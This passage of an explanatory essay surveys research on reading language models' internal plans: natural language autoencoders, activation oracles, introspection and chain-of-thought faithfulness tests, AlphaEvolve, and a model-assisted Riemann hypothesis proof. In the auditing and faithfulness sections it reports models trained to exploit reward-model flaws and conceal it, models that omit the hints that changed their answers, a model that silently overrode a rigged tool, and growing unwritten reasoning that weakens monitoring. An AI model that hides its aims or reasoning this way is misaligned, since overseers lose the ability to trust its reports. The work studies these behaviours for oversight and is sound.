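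L doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses before the main training, and then penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from the style of the guesses. After training on the guesses alone, the autoencoders explained about 30 to 40% of the variance. After the main training, they explained 60 to 80% for three Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.6.

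A verbalizer could also learn to hide a private code in readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

### How a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation represents or does.

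The valve shows how this could happen. Suppose 2% of the variance lies along one direction, where the activation has a positive component if light opens the valve and an equal negative one if heat does. Both designs are equally common, and the verbalizer states the right one with probability p. The best reconstructor relies on the statement only as far as it has proved reliable, which leaves an average error along this direction of

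0.02 × 4p(1 − p).

If the verbalizer guesses at random, p is 0.5 and the error is the full 0.02. If it is right 60% of the time, the error falls to 0.0192. Training therefore slightly rewards it for stating the pairing without hedging, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. If p is 0, the error is zero again, because the reconstructor can learn that every statement means its opposite. This is unlikely, since both copies start out using English words in their usual senses. But the whole pairing accounts for only 2% of the variance here, while the real autoencoders fail to reconstruct 20 to 40%, so one with a good score could easily get the pairing wrong or leave it out.

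Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes Chalnev's view that this figure mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

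Like the model that writes the oracle lens's phrases, the verbalizer is a capable language model and could supply a pairing itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation encodes.

### More informative, but often wrong

The researchers tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew part of what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

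More training doesn't always improve a natural language autoencoder. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on the small open model Qwen3-8B and tracked their scores on a range of tests during training. Every score improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, some kept rising, but two fell even as reconstruction continued to improve.

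One of the two comes closest of all their tests to reading a plan. Qwen had to answer math problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the description of its last activation before the answer mentioned a suitable technique, such as Vieta's formula. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training leads the descriptions to omit such details because they may help reconstruction less than other content does. The test is also lenient. The judge accepts any technique that fits the problem and the answer, so a verbalizer that guessed the problem could pass by naming a suitable technique that Qwen never used.

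To measure false statements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of ordinary text into separate claims and compare each with the text. About 64% of the claims about general themes were correct, compared with 28% of those that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of those that gave a specific detail. The false claims were usually still related to the subject. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

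A fluent description of something the activation does not support is a confabulation. The researchers found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting false ones does, but this difference is too noisy to determine whether any single claim is true.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a reward for true ones near the end of training. When they applied the reward throughout, the descriptions became vague. But their judge can check claims only against the text, so it can't reward a verbalizer for correctly describing a plan that the model hasn't written down.

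All these error rates concern the text the model was reading. If descriptions of plans are similarly reliable, "a self-regulating valve" is probably right and "heat closes it" is much more doubtful.

### Editing the description of a plan

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. The descriptions of its activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and also quoted lines of verse and a remark about a white jacket that appear nowhere in the prompt.

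To test whether the rabbit mattered, the researchers rewrote one description so that *rabbit* became *mouse*, *habit* became *house* and the carrots became cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. Using the difference should cancel errors that the two reconstructions have in common. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with *rabbit*, and *mouse* and *house* became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

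Since the edited text contains *mouse*, the added vector might just make that word more likely. A second experiment is less open to this objection because its edit changed how even numbers were related to reward. It used the prompt that asks for a random odd number but includes a formula rewarding even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always answered this prompt with an even number. The researchers edited descriptions that linked even numbers with reward so that they linked them with a penalty, and added the resulting vector at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random vectors had less effect.

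But the prompt already contained that relation, and the model's behaviour was so fragile that the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the edited state could instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since either would respond to the edit as a belief about rewards would.

A similar edit would work for the valve. An experimenter could swap *light* and *heat* in a description of the activation at the end of the request. The two versions would contain the same words, so any difference between the reconstructions would have to come from word order. If adding that difference made the model propose a valve that heat opens, with a procedure to match, the model must be able to use the relation at that point. But the edit might have supplied a plan where none existed. To establish that the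 model had already represented a relation there, the experimenter would also need to show that the original description predicts which valve the model designs without any edit.

### Finding an aim that researchers had planted

The correct answer is known in the auditing benchmark because its developers gave the model a hidden aim. They trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws in the systems that score models' answers. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the motive behind its odd habits.

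According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that had an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder could describe an idea that was absent from its own training text, which contained none of the fictional documents. However, it started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned the idea.

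The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, but those trained on layers two-thirds of the way through revealed only particular habits. Someone looking for a plan in the wrong layer might likewise find its parts but miss its purpose. The successful agents also had to identify only one lasting aim, which they could look for across many conversations. A plan for a single experiment has more parts and may exist only briefly.

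### Asking questions about an activation

An experimenter could ask what opens the valve instead of waiting for a verbalizer to mention it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes LatentQA, an early tool for asking such questions. Its developers had a language model write prompts that give a model some attribute, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about that attribute. They then trained another model to answer the questions from the prompted model's activations.

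In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called activation oracles, on a wider mixture of about a million examples. The examples included questions about prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after an activation. They then tested the oracles on information that the examples did not cover, because it was in the weights of specially trained models and not in the prompt.

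| Information to recover | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that a model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
| A hidden instruction that a model decodes and follows | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
| Facts about fictional people, in open models | About 14% | About 5% without oracle training |
| The same kind of facts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35% | About the same with less varied training |

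The oracles generalise beyond their training, but not reliably. They also answer even when they have little information, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public Qwen3 oracles and found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text and bases its answer on it.

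In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions to make this harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part that was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it using activations from the first part. This is close to training an oracle to read plans, because the second part records what the model did next. But the model might not have decided on that step by the time of the split, in which case the oracle would be learning to predict the step rather than read a plan. Together with other changes, the new questions made the oracle's answers more specific and less often invented.

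Bauer and colleagues also found that repeating a question helps. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of the oracle's single answers were right. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these were only 19.4% of all cases. Agreement might be less informative about a new design, because if the activation contains only the topic, all ten answers could describe the same obvious valve.

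An oracle can also be bad at reading one particular thing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied oracles trained on models that hide a secret word and found that each oracle rarely recovered the word hidden by the model it had trained on.

A question can also suggest its own answer. If an experimenter asks whether heat closes the valve, the oracle can answer yes without detecting anything about heat in the activation. An autoencoder receives no question, so a specific claim in its output is somewhat better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their verbalizers into question-answering tools and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10 points.

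### Can the model simply say what it planned?

If asked how it designed a valve, a language model will readily explain, but it may be making up a plausible story from the design it has just written. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) avoids this problem by inserting a known concept into the model's activations and checking whether the model reports it.

The experimenters made a concept vector for each of 50 random words by recording the model's activation as it read "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average for other words. They told the model that they might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, they added a concept vector while the model read the question and answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the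 concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the ordinary versions of the models made no false reports in 100 trials. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make the model say yes more often, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result. Still, the model missed most injections, and it may have made up much of what it said about the ones it noticed.

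Another experiment is more relevant to plans because it concerns what the model meant to say. The experimenter made the model answer with an unrelated word, such as *bread*, and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the word was an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as its own if the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that answer. So the model's account of its intentions depends partly on its earlier activations, as a real report would. But the experimenter had planted the intention, and the model sometimes made up a reason for having it.

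Several follow-ups in 2026 make the original result look more robust but also more limited. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection of injected concepts in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews further replications, including one by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models can detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is, and often guess the concept. It also describes a model that Rivera and Africa trained for the task, which detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had not been trained on, with no false reports.

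*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even accurate detection amounts to introspection. A model might detect and report anything irregular without representing its own internal state. The paper also argues that extra training may create a new ability instead of revealing an existing one. A new ability would be fine for reading plans if it were accurate. Relying on irregularity is a more serious problem, because an ordinary plan shouldn't register as irregular in the model that made it.

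The model already had a word for every concept in the injection experiment. When Lindsey injected random vectors, Opus 4.1 detected them on only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength, and the words it gave for them followed no clear pattern. It might have the same trouble detecting and naming a representation of the gel's unnamed property. Lindsey also didn't ask the model in any trial to report a relation, such as which of two injected concepts acts on the other.

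Models can also learn to make checkable claims about themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, then made the edit to check the predictions. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts that the training had not covered. For the valve, an experimenter could ask the model whether it would have proposed a different device if the request had ruled out lamps. A correct prediction would show some knowledge of how the model behaves, but it might come from a general theory of its own behaviour rather than a record of the plan.

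### What could stand in for a record of the plan?

Researchers can check a description of a plan only if they know the plan from another source. They knew the secret words, the hidden aim and the injected concepts because they had supplied them, but they have no such record when a model comes up with its own plan. They could compare the description with the finished answer, but the model may have changed its plan while writing. A verbalizer could also predict the answer correctly from the request without reading a plan.

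The mouse and reward experiments supply part of what is missing, since they tie a description to what the model does next, but they test only the edited part. The rabbit passed this test, but the white jacket in the same description was false. An experimenter would have to edit each relation separately and predict a different result each time to confirm a whole design this way.

Agreement with another tool can also support a description. In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the sum. The two methods work so differently that they are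 unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. For a new plan, though, the graph's feature dictionary might lack a feature for the original part, and then the tools could agree only about the familiar parts.

Researchers can rule out text inversion by giving the same text to different models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three versions of a model, each trained to hide a different word. The same verbalizer gave three different descriptions, which it could not have done by reconstructing the text alone. To apply this control to plans, researchers would need versions of a model that design different valves in response to the same request. The descriptions should then differ in the same way as the designs.

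A correct description of a plan should also help predict what the model would do if the request changed. So far, the tools have done badly on this test. In *Would this change your answer?*, an AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what a model would do under other conditions, in which case a better verbalizer would not help much.

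Researchers can also construct a new combination themselves, so that they at least know what went into it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with analogies, adding and subtracting the vectors for words. In the classic example, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* comes out near *queen*. The descriptions mostly named the resulting word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one, so they gave the result but not how it was produced.

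In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) mixed representations of whole documents. Their method turns each document into a small set of extra weights, which make a language model answer as if it had read the document. They blended two physics papers, one about how neural networks learn from examples and one about quantum error-correcting codes. When the second paper made up 5/12 of the blend, the model wrote an abstract about learning quantum gates. Over 50 pairs of papers, the abstracts moved from one paper towards the other as the proportions changed.

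This is closer to a record of a new idea, but still only a partial one. The blend exists in added weights, and no model planned it. The researchers also don't know what the blend should produce, even though they know what went into it. When they blended recipes for an Italian cheese pasta and a Japanese noodle soup, the model wrote a recipe for udon in a creamy Parmesan sauce. The sauce included heavy cream, which neither original recipe contains. The two recipes alone can't show whether the cream was part of the blend or the model added it while writing.

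## Is the plan made inside the model, in its written reasoning or in an outside search?

If the model added the cream while it was writing, the recipe contains a choice that no earlier activation represented. Parts of a scientific plan could arise the same way. A plan might form in the activations before the model writes anything, in written reasoning that the model rereads as it continues, or outside the model, in a loop where a program collects many proposals and keeps those that pass a test.

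These accounts make different predictions. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 times to design a self-regulating valve, and the model usually ends up with the one that light opens and heat closes.

| Where the design forms | What the 100 answers should look like | What should spoil the design |
|---|---|---|
| In activations | Nearly all the same, even without written reasoning | Editing the activations at the end of the request |
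| In written reasoning | Different, depending on what the model writes early on | Changing a sentence of the reasoning |
| In an outside loop | Most single drafts fail | Removing the test that picks the winners |

Agreement between the answers would be weak evidence by itself, because the answers would also agree if the design were obvious. One plan can also draw on all three sources. An outside search loop needs a model to write each proposal, and the model may work out part of a proposal before writing it. So it makes more sense to ask how much of a plan each source supplies.

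### A loop that keeps what works

The best-known loop of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and which searches for computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a second program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
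3. A language model proposes edits to the chosen program. The original system used a fast version of Gemini for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the result, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score. The database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. The cycle then starts again from step 2.

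An experimenter searching for a valve would replace the programs with descriptions of an apparatus and score each one in a simulator by how regularly the flow pulses, and the valve that heat opens and light closes would score zero.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 7 × 7 = 49. The language model improved a search program that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error, and that program, rather than the model, found the new method. The method may therefore never have existed in the model's activations, although the search would not have succeeded without the model's edits.

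How much selection supplies depends on how often the model succeeds without it. If a fraction p of the model's drafts pass the test, keeping one that passes adds

log₂(1/p) bits

to what the model supplied. Take the elaborate device with 120 possible pairings of causes and effects, and suppose that only one of them works. A model that pairs them at random has p = 1/120, so the test supplies all 6.9 bits. If half of the model's drafts work, the test supplies one bit and the model the other 5.9.

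Repeated rounds can achieve much more than a single selection. Suppose a good design needs ten improvements, each of which appears in one draft out of 100. The chance that one draft contains all ten is 1 in 100¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If the loop keeps each improvement when it appears, it needs only about 10 × 100 = 1,000 drafts. The plan accumulates in the database, and each time the model reads the latest version and changes a little of it. This works only if each improvement raises the score by itself, which is often not the case in experiments. For example, a way for heat to close the valve is useless until the design also has a way to open it.

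Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve to see what each contributed. On two kinds of mathematical problem, results got worse when the system always started from the original program instead of building on its own successes, and when it used only a small language model. So selection and the quality of the proposals both matter, and the balance seems to be shifting towards the model. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor, used millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve can work with thousands. By the measure above, a thousandfold drop moves about ten bits from selection to the model, though the comparison is rough because the two systems worked on programs of different sizes.

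The loop also needs a fast test that bad drafts rarely pass. A simulator might provide one for the valve, but for most experiments the only reliable test is to run them. GPT-5's cloning procedure came from a loop in which human scientists did the testing, which is too slow for thousands of drafts.

### Changing one written step

Written reasoning can hold a plan only if the text affects what comes after it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by checking whether a model's answer changed when they cut its reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with dots.

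The results differed greatly between tasks. On multiple-choice science questions, the answer rarely depended on the written reasoning, so the model had mostly determined it beforehand. On algebra word problems, removing all the reasoning changed the answer more than half the time. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't help, so the model needed the content of the text, not just more tokens. Rewording the text did little harm, which suggests that the useful part was its ordinary meaning.

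These tests treat the reasoning as a whole, whereas in *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of single sentences. They cut off a model's reasoning on a hard mathematics problem just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and kept the continuations in which the next sentence meant something different from the original. They measured the original sentence's effect by how much the final answers in these continuations differed from those the model reached when the sentence stayed in place.

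Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that carried out a calculation. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was heading for an answer of 5 × 4 = 20. Then it wrote that it could instead convert the number to decimal. The decimal value is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the correct answer is 19. Multiplying gives one digit too many because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the initial zero doesn't count. The model became much more likely to get the right answer once it had written the sentence about converting to decimal.

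The sentence is a small plan, and the experiment gives some evidence about where it came from. All the continuations start from the same activations, yet in many of them the model did something else. The activations may have included the conversion as one candidate, but they had not committed the model to it. Random sampling of tokens determined which plan the model wrote, and the model then followed that plan.

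The same test would work for the valve. Suppose the model's reasoning includes "the heat of the reaction could close the valve", and the experimenter removes this sentence and lets the model continue. If 95 of 100 continuations still propose a valve that heat closes, the sentence was not needed. The design might already be in the activations, or the earlier text might make it obvious. If only 20 continuations propose it, the model settled on using heat to close the valve when it wrote that sentence, at least in that run.

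Written reasoning can strongly affect a plan and still leave out part of what led to it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models by adding hints about the answer to their prompts. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, presents a broad set of tests, some of which also rely on interventions. It warns that how much written reasoning reveals may change with training methods, data or larger models.

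A model's written reasoning could omit where a new plan came from. A model that remembers the valve from a patent might write a neat deduction from the properties of gels. Removing a sentence from that deduction might not change the plan, because the model would still remember the patent.

A model can also build a plan using both its written reasoning and its activations. In the scrambled block puzzles, the model's representations of the action words improved as it wrote about them. If a valve design developed the same way, the relations in the design would be partly in the text and partly in activations that the text had produced.

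### How much can a model work out without writing?

If a model couldn't design anything without written reasoning, it would have to form its plans in that reasoning. Recent models can do a lot without it. Researchers usually measure how much by how long people take to solve the same problems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. In its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute also published a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

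The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports the institute's estimates for mathematics in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models the institute had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a different set of tasks. It estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves almost every task in the test set. The same researchers had forecast from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30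 minutes by the end of the decade.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This makes sense because a model in pretraining has to predict each token of a text without first writing notes. The finding also means that reinforcement on written answers, which Hanna and Ameisen suspect encourages planning, is not the only way for a model to become able to do more internally.

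We can't infer how many internal steps a model needs for a problem that takes a student forty minutes, because the student may spend most of that time looking for the right technique while the model recognises it at once. But recognition probably doesn't explain all of the progress. Astra also improved clearly on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of table entries that each give the location of the next. A model can't find the end of a chain it has never seen just by recalling a technique.

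Designing the valve also differs from solving a competition problem, where the answer may be a single number and the model can discard each intermediate result after using it. A plan for the valve has to keep its intermediate steps, because they make up the plan. On the other hand, the model gets another pass through its layers for every token of the design it writes, so it doesn't have to finish the plan before writing the first word. The figures make it much more plausible that a current model could work out the valve's whole cycle internally. But they measure what a model can do without written reasoning, and a model that is able to write out its reasoning may still rely on doing so.

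### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 is probably the most impressive plan that a language model has helped to produce. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the primes stray as little as possible from their expected frequency.

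Claude had already made progress on the problem that August, when Anthropic asked it to attempt a proof. It failed to prove it, but according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, it raised a known lower bound on the share of zeros that must lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The model explored 650 ideas that didn't work, then coordinated about 60 subagents (other instances of the model that work on parts of a task), and produced 31 million tokens in two sessions.

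With 650 failures, this looks like a search. The model might have kept drawing ideas more or less independently until one worked, as in the first round of a loop, or it might have built the successful idea from what it learned by writing about the failures. Both explanations fit 650 failures, so the count doesn't show which is right.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, produced the full proof with Claude. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced, so the proof had at least one source outside the collaboration.

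According to the announcement, Alpöge found a direction by seeing how to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, then steered the work towards a similar situation in the real one. From there, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The argument descends from a method by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves. In its simplest form, one builds a polynomial that is zero at every point one wants to count, and zero m times over at each. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when they are counted like this, so the number of points N satisfies

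mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

A higher multiplicity m gives a better bound, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. The new proof imitates it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the length of the chain grows like √X. If the constant of proportionality were one, a sum up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts.

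The accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, writes that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using the chain. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes credits Claude only with the chain's length, and says that ideas from the simplified problem "led us to examine chaining theta lifts". Alpöge adds that the length could hardly have been anything else. If so, the original step was to think of a chain at all, and the announcement does not make clear whether Alpöge or Claude did that.

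The announcement is also partly Claude's own account, since Claude compiled the timeline and wrote a summary that Alpöge mostly paraphrased for the areas Claude knew better. A model can make up such an account afterward, so this is weak evidence about the process.

### What 17 million lines of Lean record

Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. The Lean archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Maier reports that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

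The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the day after its release, on the grounds that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on found no errors.

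A proof checker verifies only that each step follows from earlier ones. The order of the files need not match the order in which Claude and Alpöge had the ideas, and a proof that compiles doesn't record failed attempts. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. If the same ideas can be written in two such different ways, neither text is a good guide to how the model represented them internally.

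Lean could also have served as the test in a loop. Claude could have tried one proof of a lemma after another until Lean accepted one, and much of the detail in the hundreds of thousands of lemmas may have been produced this way. But Lean only checks whether a proof is complete and correct. It doesn't score how promising a strategy is, so it could not have picked the chain of theta lifts over rival ideas before much of the proof existed. Something else must have made the chain seem worth pursuing, whether Alpöge's judgment, Claude's written reasoning, a calculation in a simpler case or a representation in Claude's activations.

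According to Maier, as of 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. Rubinstein has since been writing a guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version, which is 265 pages long, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, but doesn't prove them. When people do understand the argument, they will be able to state its key ideas clearly, but their own representation of those ideas might differ from Claude's as much as the guide differs from the Lean code.

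If Anthropic has kept the conversation, researchers could learn more by restarting the model just before it suggested the length √X and letting it continue 100 times. If it suggested √X nearly every time, the conversation up to that point had already determined the suggestion. They could then go back to a point where the suggestion was still unlikely and look for the sentence that made it likely.

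To find out how the model represented the idea at that point, researchers would also have to read its activations, which would be hard to do for this proof. The J-lens would reveal little, because its list of words just before the suggestion might contain *theta*, *chain* and *root*, but the same words would fit a chain whose length grows like the cube root of X.
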